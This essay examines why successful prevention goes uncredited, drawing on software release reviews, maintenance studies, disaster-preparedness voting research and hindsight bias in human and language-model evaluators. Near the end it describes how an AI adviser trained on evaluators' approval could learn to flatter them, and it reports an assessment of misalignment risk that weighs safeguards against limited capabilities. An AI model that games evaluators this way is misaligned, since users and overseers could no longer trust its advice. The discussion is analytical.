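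If a team knows only that the system stayed up after a software release, an earlier warning about the release looks exaggerated. The same warning looks very good if the team also sees in the logs that memory use reached 99% of the limit before traffic happened to fall.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on aftershock warnings following California's Loma Prieta earthquake. Residents who had suffered little damage in the first shock tended to assume that later threats would also do little harm. But Dillon cites a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter of two hurricanes in the same season. People in South Carolina had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. The study found no "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran followed, and the needless evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions.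 Research on farm accidents is also divided. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* cites studies in which near misses made farmers more cautious and others in which they became less cautious.

These findings are awkward for advisers whose advice people follow. A visible close call can vindicate a warning without anyone getting hurt, but a thorough fix prevents close calls as well as failures. Memory use never gets near the limit, and the logs show nothing unusual, just as they would have if the reviewer had been wrong.

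### Rewarding the lucky manager

A team that treats luck as skill will also reward the wrong people. Suppose 100 managers each oversee three releases like those in the software example. Fifty pay for the fix each time, and the other fifty never do.

After three releases, about 48 of the careful managers and 26 of the gamblers will have had no failures. A director who looks only at failures will favour careful managers, who make up about 65% of those without one. But the careful managers have each spent $60,000 on fixes, and the gamblers have spent nothing. If the director promotes the ten managers who had no failures and spent least, all ten will be gamblers. On average, their future releases will cost four times as much as a careful manager's.

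A longer record helps, though slowly. After ten releases, only about five gamblers will have had no failures, but they will still be at the top of the director's list.

About 24 of the gamblers will have at least one failure in the first three releases, and the director will probably blame them for it, although they made the same choices as the ten who were promoted.

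## What organisations and voters reward

The director who promotes ten gamblers will face the consequences for years, because those ten will set budgets and decide whom to promote next. They have concluded from their own careers that fixes waste money.

Repenning and Sterman spent a decade studying why programmes to improve quality and maintenance so often fail, although companies that take such programmes seriously tend to outperform their competitors. Their paper *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), which got its title from an engineer at a car company, explains how a company can keep neglecting prevention even when its managers are talented and dedicated.

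### How pressure drives out prevention

Their explanation starts from a simple relation:

output = hours spent working × output per hour

Maintenance, training and tracing the causes of defects all raise output per hour, but slowly. Improving a machine's yield takes a few months, and improving something as complicated as product development can take several years. Without this work, output per hour declines because machines wear out and procedures go out of date.

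The trouble develops in steps:

1. Output falls short of a target, and managers press people to produce more.
2. People give up breaks and work overtime. When they run out of hours, they skip maintenance, training and the search for causes.
3. Output rises at once, because the machines and procedures are still in good condition.
4. Months later, breakdowns and defects increase, and output falls below where it started.
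5. Managers see a new shortfall and press harder.

Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. Suppose someone spends 36 hours a week producing one unit an hour, and four hours on maintenance, which is just enough to keep productivity steady. If they drop the maintenance, weekly output rises from 36 units to 40. If productivity then falls by 2% a month, output is back below 36 in the sixth month and at about 31 after a year. Resuming four hours of maintenance then would cut output further, to about 28, before productivity began to recover. A manager who tries this and checks the results too early will conclude that maintenance doesn't work.

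Managers also misread the early success, because they can't easily see what people have stopped doing. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager needs six more hours' worth of productive work from each person each week. Under pressure, people find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and concludes that people had been slacking for six hours a week, three times the true amount. When output drops months later, the manager remembers that pressure worked last time.

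Staff make this worse by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at one firm called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone overstated their own progress and hoped someone else's defects would be found first. When managers discover the shortcuts, they trust staff less and monitor them more.

The trap also affects careers. A company with constant emergencies promotes the people who rescue troubled projects, and those people tend to favor others like themselves. One project leader said his company's culture rewarded heroes and added, "Frankly, that's how I got where I've gotten."

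The theory began with two improvement programmes at a large carmaker. Repenning and Sterman developed it through computer simulations and more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil. The interviews are good evidence of how the trap works from the inside, but much weaker evidence of how common it is, and the simulations can show only what follows from their assumptions.

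### Du Pont and the Lima refinery

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont compared its maintenance with that of the best companies in its industry. It was spending 10–30% more per dollar of plant value, yet its plants were available 10–15% less of the time. Cost cuts, such as those after the 1973 oil crisis, help explain how a chemical company gets into this position. Broken equipment has to be repaired, so managers who must save money cut the maintenance that prevents breakdowns. Breakdowns then increase, leaving mechanics even less time for prevention.

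A team at Du Pont turned this history into a game in which staff ran a simulated plant. Players who invested in planned maintenance saw costs rise and availability fall before both improved. By the end of 1992, about 1,200 people had played it. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. The plants that joined may already have had keener managers, so the programme may not have caused the whole difference.

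BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen the same thing happen in the game and carried on. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team stopped the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The job took two weeks and cost $5,000, and members of the team had known how to do it for eight years.

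These cases suggest that prevention was worthwhile. Repenning and Sterman did not measure how much credit people received for it, so their evidence on that point comes mostly from interviews. The Lima workers got some public recognition. BP had announced that it would close the refinery, and when another company bought it in 1998, the local newspaper's headline was "Oil Refinery Rescued". But these workers had years of breakdowns to compare with, so they could point to a fall from 640 failures to 131. Staff at a refinery that has always been well maintained can't show such an improvement.

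A member of the Du Pont team predicted that "As soon as you get the problems down, people will be taken away", and that the problems would then return. Company-wide job cuts later limited how far the programme could expand.

### A team without its reviewer

The same thing can happen to the software reviewer. Suppose the team makes 40 releases a year and pays a reviewer $150,000 a year to check them. One release in ten carries a 20% risk of a $500,000 failure, and each time the team makes a $20,000 fix that cuts the risk to 1%. Without a reviewer, the team would expect to lose $400,000 a year to failures. With one, it spends $230,000 a year on the reviewer and the four fixes, and expects to lose another $20,000 to the remaining risk. The reviewer therefore saves the team $150,000 a year on average.

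After several quiet years, a new manager cuts the post. There is a 41% chance that the next year also passes without a failure (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If it does, the manager can report that the cut saved $230,000 and did no harm.

When a release eventually fails, engineers leave their other work to restore the system and then catch up by testing less. If this doubles the number of risky releases to eight a year, expected losses double to $800,000, and the chance of a year without a failure drops to 17%. Each new failure takes more time away from testing.

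The manager now looks for a cause. An engineer wrote the faulty change last week, but the decision to cut the reviewer is at least a year old. The manager is likely to blame the engineer, ask everyone to work harder, and thank whoever restarted the system in the middle of the night.

The failure would have vindicated the reviewer if the team had ignored a warning, but there is no warning on file.

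This loop starts because the danger seems small, whereas managers in the factories cut prevention because output was too low. The prediction at Du Pont is the closest that Repenning and Sterman come to the reviewer's case. The team can also escape the loop. Now that it has cut the post, it can compare several years of almost no failures with later years that had roughly one each, a comparison it couldn't make while it made every fix. A manager who keeps records and looks back far enough could see the difference, but only after the failures have happened.

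### Relief wins votes

Voters usually know less than the manager, because few of them see what was spent. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined whether American presidents gain votes by spending on natural disasters. They used county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, along with total federal disaster spending in each county over the three years before each election. They separated relief, which is spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, which is spending beforehand, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself across elections and controlled for national trends, disaster damage and the previous vote.

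Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points. On average, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Government spending matched these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

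Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the following cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million in spending avoided $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar in a single four-year cycle. Including the benefits in later cycles, with 4% a year allowed for interest and 6% for depreciation, raised the total to about $15 per dollar.

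This figure is rough. The statistical uncertainty in the 0.105 alone gives a 95% range of about $3 to $27, though even at $3 the average project was a good investment. The figure is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra accept that the next project may be worth less than past ones if the government has already chosen the most urgent. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports a U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimate of $13.

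Confusion over which president deserved the credit is probably not the main reason voters did not reward preparedness spending, since projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no more votes than others. Large projects also earned no more votes than small ones. Voters did not respond only to the most recent spending either, since money spent in the final year before an election had much the same effect as money spent over three years.

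The contrast between relief and preparedness is less clear because voters rewarded relief that the government paid directly to individuals, but not relief for collective needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals. Voters may simply have been rewarding direct payments, in which case preparedness did no worse than relief for collective needs.

Healy and Malhotra suggest another explanation, which they did not test, that voters can't observe how much damage a disaster would have done without preparedness spending. People reviewing an expert's judgement have the same problem.

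### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is the idea that effective preparation looks unnecessary because it limits the damage. The term dates from at least 1949 and became popular again during the COVID-19 pandemic. The reactions to the Year 2000 repairs and the Montreal Protocol fit this pattern.

The economist Alex Tabarrok calls this the prophet's paradox and uses it to help explain why governments were unprepared for COVID-19. In the abstract of his paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), he blames ordinary political incentives, including short-sighted voters and fear of blame, more than individual leaders. In an extract, also on Marginal Revolution, he asks how much credit the captain of the Titanic would have received for avoiding the iceberg. Citing Healy and Malhotra's study, he concludes that politicians "are paid to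 deal with emergencies not to avoid them".

He supports this with the finding of Britain's COVID inquiry that planners had concentrated on coping with a disease rather than preventing its spread. His theory predicts this, though the planners may also have believed that nobody could stop a fast-spreading disease.

Healy and Malhotra measured whether spending on preparedness won votes. Tabarrok goes beyond their data when he argues that successful prevention also lowers trust, which makes the next precaution harder to take. To test this, researchers would have to track public opinion before and after an averted disaster and compare it with opinion in a place that had faced no threat.

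### What voters say they want

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) object in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that election results do not show what voters want. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in a 2023 follow-up. The samples were not random, but the researchers used quotas and weights.

Survey respondents were told how prevention differs from relief and that more spending might require higher taxes. When asked which should have priority, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. "Much more" spending on prevention had the support of 29%, 7 percentage points more than for relief. Large majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first, though only about half of each group wanted to spend more on it.

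Support for each approach was only somewhat lower among people who had also read the opposing arguments. Participants read nine reasons to put prevention first and ten to put relief first, in one order or the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the arguments for it and 0.72 among those who had read both sides. For relief, the averages were 0.61 and 0.55. Since nobody can consistently put both first, some participants must have been agreeing with whatever they had just read, but prevention had more support than relief either way.

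To see whether these opinions would affect votes, Gilens and colleagues had everyone rate four versions of a governor running for re-election. Two had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on either prevention or relief, and two had declined to do so. Spending more on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. It raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

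Real ballots provide some support. Gilens and colleagues found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with disaster preparedness. Legislatures had put 11 of these on general-election ballots, and voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on general-election ballots over a similar period. Prevention was about as popular as other causes, but one more defeat would have lowered its approval rate to 73%, so the data can't show that it was more popular.

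In an earlier survey, reported in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to split a fixed $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among respondents given no further information, the median share for preparedness was 48%. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly below half, while Gilens and colleagues read it as strong support because it is far above the real share. The second reading is more convincing, since preparedness received about 6% of combined federal spending on the two, according to Healy and Malhotra's figures. Still, people without a firm opinion might also choose a split close to the middle.

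Some of Bechtel and Mannino's participants first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave about $5 million more to preparedness, up from an average of $44 million. Telling people the counterfactual increased the amount they gave, but the effect was small for such a large potential saving.

Another question concerned a dam on a river that floods once every ten years. The dam would reduce the cost of a flood from $100 million to $80 million. Even when it cost only $2 million to build, which is what it would save in an average year, more than 30% of people opposed it or were undecided.

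### Not caring or not knowing

If most people favour prevention, something else must explain why Healy and Malhotra found that it won no votes. Gilens and colleagues think voters may not hear about it. News organisations cover the aftermath of a flood, when relief arrives, but have little reason to report on a drainage project in a dry year. Participants in the governor experiment, by contrast, read exactly what the governor had done and what it cost.

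Politicians may be part of the reason preparedness goes uncredited. Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022). They report that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but that legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. According to the 2035 Initiative, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief.

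A mistaken belief of this kind could sustain itself, much as the managers' belief that their workers were lazy did. A legislator who expects no reward for prevention has no reason to publicise it. Voters then don't hear about it and can't reward it, so the legislator's belief seems to be confirmed at the next election.

In Georgia Tech's account, Short, a co-author of the governor experiment, tells officials they are wrong to assume voters won't reward prevention. This claim is too confident for officials whose work gets no publicity, because the experiment shows what voters might do if they knew about the work. The experiment also used an imaginary governor with no opponent and no other record to judge.

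People don't always reward prevention even when they know about it. Hartmann's *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?* reports an experiment in a region of rural Malawi that has severe floods almost every year. Participants saw the prevention and relief policies of imaginary candidates and chose between them, and they rewarded relief more. Hartmann's explanation is that voters value effective preparedness as much as effective relief but expect preparedness to be less effective. That expectation would be reasonable for people who have seen repeated floods despite promises to prepare for them.

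Distrust may also lead voters to prefer disaster relief to prevention. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a laboratory experiment on how voters lose trust when they know that leaders can benefit personally from a policy. Gilens and colleagues found less sign of this, as their participants did not consider possible corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief.

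In an American experiment, *Prevention or relief?* (2026), people read about an imaginary community facing a flood. They did not support relief more than prevention, and they favoured prevention if the residents had been uncooperative with government policies. The results vary less randomly than they first appear to, because the studies put people in different positions:

| Study | Did people learn about the prevention? | Situation | Result |
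|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and Malhotra | Only if they happened to hear of it | Real elections, with and without recent disasters | Relief rewarded, preparedness not |
| Gilens and colleagues | Yes | No particular disaster | Prevention rewarded more |
| *Prevention or relief?* | Yes | A flood threatens | No overall preference for relief |
| Hartmann | Yes | A flood has happened | Relief rewarded more |

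People who knew about the prevention supported it when the disaster was still in the future or only a general possibility. The one experiment set after a flood found the opposite, but it also took place in a different country, so the timing may not explain the difference. None of the experiments put people in the position of the reviewer's manager, who knows about the precaution, has paid for it, and then sees nothing happen.

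### After a quiet period

Public support for preventing a disaster may not survive a long period without one. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, California voters approved a ballot measure that provided $4.1 billion for flood protection. Healy and Malhotra argue that voters acted only because of Katrina. Experts had called California's flood danger a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after the hurricane. Gilens and colleagues point out that a poll two weeks before the vote put support at 59.6%, close to the actual 64.3%, so people evidently meant what they told the pollsters. Both accounts can be right, since voters may sincerely want flood protection for a year or two after a flood.

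New Orleans residents seem to have lost interest in flood protection quickly. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters called flood protection their top concern. The fall is exaggerated because the two polls asked different questions, and some people may have thought the repairs were going well. An older levee project, begun after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, had also lost momentum. It was due to be finished in 1978, but the date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck.

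In their national surveys, Gilens and colleagues found a smaller decline. As the pandemic faded from the news between 2021 and 2023, support for more spending on prevention fell by 6.6 points on their 100-point scale, about twice the fall for relief. Prevention still had the most support by a wide margin. But the pandemic did happen, so the decline shows how people forget a harm, not how they react when someone averts one.

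It is also unclear how much people learn from disasters. Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through one, or whose county had suffered heavy damage, were no more willing than others to pay for preparedness. Patience was a better predictor of willingness to pay. This suggests that a lack of harm may not reduce support for preparedness either.

Voters may reward prevention more when they can see it. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the governing Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to the party in the counties with grants than elsewhere. They call the result only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration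 cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme had reportedly helped to limit the damage from that earthquake.

A mayor who built the dam in Bechtel and Mannino's question would struggle to get credit for it, even from well-informed voters. With one flood every ten years on average, there is a 66% chance that none will occur during a four-year term, and the city will have paid for a dam that has not yet prevented any damage. If the river does flood, voters will see $80 million of damage, and the mayor will have only an engineer's estimate that it would have been $100 million without the dam.

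## Human and AI advisers judged by their results

An AI model could estimate how much damage a dam prevented, or evaluate an estimate made by someone else. Neither a human nor an AI can observe what would have happened without the dam. But people may judge an AI adviser's mistakes more harshly than a human's, and an AI evaluator may not share all the biases of a human one.

### After a visible error

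In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. This is now called algorithm aversion. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, attribute it partly to a belief that human intuition picks up things a machine cannot measure. The original experiments used statistical forecasting models, so the effect may be weaker or stronger for today's AI assistants.

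An AI adviser can also lose influence without making a mistake. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues. Participants repeatedly played a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers varied whether the partner was a person or a bot and, separately, which one they told the participant it was. The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot.

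Yasseri and colleagues also suggest, as a question for research, that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to return the favour. If the same holds for advice, people would take an AI reviewer's catches for granted and notice its misses, much as they do with an employee whose job is to catch faults.

### Following good advice and following bad advice

Someone who trusts an AI adviser less after a mistake will follow less of its advice, both bad and good. Whether this helps depends on how much of each they stop following. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance on good and bad advice separately in ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The questions had two possible answers, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or whether a video was fake. The AI was right 77% of the time.

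People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. In 100 typical cases, this works out as follows:

| | Cases | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| AI wrong, person right | 13 | 2.6 | 10.4 |

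The advice corrected about seven mistakes and caused nearly three, for a net gain of 4.5 correct answers. If people had accepted the AI's answer every time they disagreed with it, they would have gained eight.

Berger and colleagues analyse these choices with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from their general leaning towards one response. Let H be the share of correct advice that people follow when they disagree with it, and F the share of incorrect advice. Then

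discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

caution = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. (The usual name for F is the false-alarm rate, but it describes a mistake by the person taking the advice. A false alarm in a warning is a mistake by the adviser.)

With H at 34% and F at 20%, discrimination is about 0.43 and caution about 0.63. Discrimination would be zero for someone who could not tell good advice from bad, and caution would be zero for someone with no general leaning towards accepting or rejecting advice. On average, people were poor at telling good AI advice from bad and reluctant to take any of it.

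A visible error can easily make people more cautious without making them better at spotting bad advice. Suppose they become cautious enough to follow only 10% of incorrect advice. If their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect stays the same, they will follow only about 20% of correct advice. In 100 cases, the AI will cause 1.3 mistakes instead of 2.6, but correct 4.1 instead of 7.1. The net gain falls from 4.5 to 2.8, although a manager who counts only the mistakes the AI caused will see an improvement.

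Explanations did not reliably solve the problem. In four of the datasets, people also made a further 50,000 decisions with an AI that explained its answers, and Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern of better discrimination or less caution. Expert dermatologists, for example, were no more accurate when the advice came with an explanation.

These results fit algorithm aversion but do not establish it, because the study did not compare AI advice with the same advice from a person. People may be just as reluctant to change their first answer when a colleague disagrees. Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's advice, settled each disagreement. The second person would have sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, about twice the rate at which people changed their own minds. Part of this gap probably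 arises because the first person had already committed to an answer. But the comparison is not quite even, since the first person had by definition got these cases wrong.

Responsibility may add to the caution. Berger and colleagues note that society can hold a human expert legally and ethically accountable, but not an algorithm. So a doctor who follows bad AI advice cannot shift much of the blame to the algorithm.

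People can also rely on AI too much, especially under time pressure or when they know that it usually performs better than they do. The right amount of caution depends on who is more accurate. In one of the datasets, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have been much more accurate if they had taken more of its advice, even without getting better at telling when it was right.

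### When people heed an AI's warnings

A lesion is cancerous or harmless whatever the AI recommends, so Berger and colleagues could count how often people rejected good advice. Researchers often can't make such a count for preventive advice.

A team that acts on a correct warning from an AI model reviewing its software gets no sign that the warning was right. If the team ignores such a warning, usually nothing goes wrong that it can see. Neither experience encourages the team to follow the next warning.

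A human reviewer has the same problem. But if people also judge algorithms more harshly for visible errors, the one failure in 100 fixed releases will reduce trust in the AI more than it would in a person, and the failures the AI prevented would not restore that trust. Losing trust in the AI over that failure would be a particularly bad mistake, because a failure despite the fix can be evidence that the warning was right.

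An AI's visible errors may also accumulate faster because it can do more work. Suppose a human reviewer checks 400 releases a year and an AI checks 100,000. For both reviewers, one release in ten carries a 20% risk, and the team fixes it.

| | Human reviewer | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 40 | 10,000 |
| Expected failures despite the fix | 0.4 | 100 |
| Expected failures prevented | 7.6 | 1,900 |

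The AI and the human reviewer have the same success rate. But if a director asks for a list of incidents, the AI's list will have about a hundred entries, while the human reviewer's has a 67% chance of being empty. Dividing each count by the number of warnings removes the AI's disadvantage, but it doesn't show which releases the AI saved.

### Language models as evaluators

A language model that evaluates advice was trained on text written by people, many of whom already knew how events had turned out. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in management decisions. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias, the models averaged 0.33 for hindsight bias. GPT-4o scored 0.34, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.17 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.53. For most biases in the study, a model would score 0.33 if it answered 60%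 in one version of a question and 40% in the other.

Those models are now old. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports a more recent test, which used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Each model first estimated how likely an outcome was from the situation alone. In separate conversations, it was told that the outcome had happened and had to say what it would have predicted. One version of the prompt told the model to set the outcome aside, and another asked the same question without that instruction.

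The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in the model's estimate of an outcome's probability after the model was told that the outcome had happened. The last column combines two figures that Jhang reports separately.

| Model | Told to set the outcome aside | Not told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | −1.9 | +9.0 |
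| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 |

With the instruction, none of the models showed hindsight bias on average, and most slightly overcorrected. By contrast, Fischhoff's students still showed a gap of 9.2 points after a similar instruction.

Without the instruction, three of the models raised their estimates by more than 45 points. A shift this large looks more like a different reading of the question than a distorted judgement of the past. The models may have reported that the outcome was near certain because it had happened. Either way, a manager who gives GPT-6.1 Sol the full history of a release that went smoothly and asks how likely it was to go well may get an answer close to 100% and conclude that the reviewer's warning was baseless.

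Jhang planned to test the instruction's effect only for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the high-effort version of Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the effect was small in both. The largest differences were in models for which the comparison was exploratory, although they are far too large to be chance. The situations also came from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training.

The form of the answer also affected the results. Jhang asked the models for five weighted estimates instead of one, because averaging several estimates from the same person can improve accuracy. With the instruction to set the outcome aside, this change moved the high-effort version of Gemini 3.8 Flash from about −4.0 points to +0.5. It moved gpt-oss-120b up by about six points, giving it a hindsight bias it had not shown with a single answer.

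These tests concern how probable an outcome seemed. They do not measure outcome bias, and Malberg and colleagues did not include it among the 30 biases they tested. A model that passes Jhang's test could still show outcome bias. An experimenter could check by giving the model Baron and Hershey's bypass case, varying only whether the patient survives, and comparing its ratings of the physician.

### Records written after the event

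It is easier to tell a model to ignore the outcome when the outcome is a single sentence in the prompt, but in a medical record, later events can affect which symptoms the doctor wrote down and which tests appear. Jhang, Matsuura and colleagues found in 2026 that models' comparisons of clinical timelines shifted with the outcome in a way consistent with hindsight bias.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a way to detect when a model uses information from the future. Each piece of evidence in a patient's record has a random four-character code. If a model judging a decision cites the code of a test result that was not yet available, it must have used hindsight, because it could not have guessed the code. The method gives a minimum estimate of how often this happens, since a later result can influence a model without being cited. In the audit, models given the complete record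 relied on evidence that was not yet available at the time of the decision.

The case description can also contain hindsight before the model reads it. Researchers build tests of AI diagnosis from old hospital records because they cannot examine the original patients again. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) checks separately for several ways knowledge of the answer could reach the model. Its five planned tests found no leak through simulated laboratory results. To estimate how much hindsight comes from the written case, it uses triage records, the brief notes staff make when a patient arrives, to reconstruct what was known at that point. The difference between the two versions gives only an upper limit on this hindsight, because the hospital data contain no full bedside history from that time.

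The same thing could happen when an engineer gives an AI evaluator a summary of a software release that went smoothly. The engineer may leave out the memory problem that prompted the warning because it no longer seems important. Even if the model fully followed an instruction to ignore the result, it could then underestimate the risk. For well-known events, the model's training data may also include the result. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, on the limits of asking models to forecast past events as if the outcomes were unknown.

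### A model that weighs human advice

Feng and colleagues studied algorithm aversion with an AI model receiving the advice instead of the usual human. In each round, ChatGPT-4 saw two predictions, the correct answer from the previous round and both predictors' errors in that round. It then made its own prediction. The researchers labelled the predictors as human, as machine-learning models or not at all, and ran 200 rounds for each combination and order of labels.

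The weight of each prediction was measured by how close the model's final answer came to it. If the two predictions are 40 and 60 and the model answers 55, the prediction of 60 has a weight of 75% and the prediction of 40 has a weight of 25%.

When both predictors made similarly large errors, labelling a prediction as human reduced its weight by 1.5 percentage points compared with no label. A machine-learning label made no significant difference. When both made similarly small errors, the human label reduced the weight by 1.2 points. The model seemed to give human advice slightly less weight whether the errors were large or small.

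The detailed results do not support the further claim in the paper's abstract that the model penalised human errors more severely than algorithmic ones. Each extra unit of error in the previous round reduced the weight the model gave a human's next prediction by 0.289 points and an algorithm's by 0.301. The human started with less weight but lost it at almost the same rate, or if anything slightly more slowly.

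In the rounds with large errors, the model gave the human predictions less weight, although the trust it reported in human, algorithmic and unlabelled predictors did not differ significantly. A company that asks an AI evaluator whether it treats human and AI advisers equally should therefore also check the evaluator's decisions.

The experiment tested only ChatGPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, and the discount was small. The model was given the correct answer after every round, so it could judge every prediction fairly by its result. An evaluator of preventive advice usually can't do this, so if a model had even a slight preference for one kind of adviser, that preference could affect its judgements more.

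### Approval, results and reasoning as training signals

An AI adviser learns partly from how evaluators score its advice during training, so their biases can affect the advice it gives. Developers training a model to review software releases, for example, could reward it for evaluators' immediate approval, for results or for sound reasoning.

With immediate approval, an evaluator scores the advice as soon as they read it. This is fast, and later results cannot distort the score. But the evaluator has to guess whether the advice will help, and the model can influence that guess. It might learn to reassure teams that want to release on time, or to give impressive warnings to evaluators who like thoroughness.

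Rewarding results removes the guess but makes the reward depend partly on luck. Over many releases with a 20% risk of failure, a reward based on total losses will correctly favour the warning. On a single release, silence will look better about 80% of the time. A developer who rewards the model for each release that ends without a failure or an unnecessary expense will therefore mostly reward silence.

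Averaging works only if the harm occurs often enough to appear in the data. If a disaster has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in each case, a training run with 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing no disasters. A model trained on those results would learn to treat precautions against the disaster as a waste of money.

Developers can avoid rewarding luck by scoring the reasoning instead of the outcome. An evaluator would check whether the evidence supported the 20% estimate and whether the fix was worth making, and would give the same score however the release turned out. In principle, this suits preventive advice best, but it requires an evaluator who can recognise good reasoning. A weak evaluator may reward an argument that only sounds careful, as can also happen when developers reward immediate approval.

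In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed a version of the second approach called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS. Before scoring a piece of advice, the evaluator sees a simulation of what might happen to someone who follows it. In tests on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, models trained this way served users better than models trained on immediate ratings.

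Seeing results improved evaluation here but biased it in Baron and Hershey's experiments, because the evaluators began with different information. Suppose a shopping assistant claims that a television has a feature it lacks. A customer who scores the advice immediately will be pleased with it, but one who scores it after the television arrives will mark it down because the claim was false. The evaluators in Baron and Hershey's experiments already had every relevant fact about the decision, so they learned from the result only whether the decision maker had been lucky.

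Preventive advice that people follow is closer to the second situation. A simulation of one release with the fix would almost always show no failure and a $20,000 cost, whether or not the warning was right. To help the evaluator, the simulation would also have to run the release without the fix many times, since four out of five of those runs would end without a failure. The evaluator would then depend on the simulator to estimate the 20% chance of failure correctly.

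### A low risk with two explanations

AI developers also have to explain why something has not gone wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that as of July 2026 there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models acting against their developers' or users' intentions. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this claim. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

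The absence of a catastrophe could not have shown whether the models were incapable of causing one or the safeguards had stopped them. To tell which, METR needed separate evidence about what the models could do and how well the safeguards worked.

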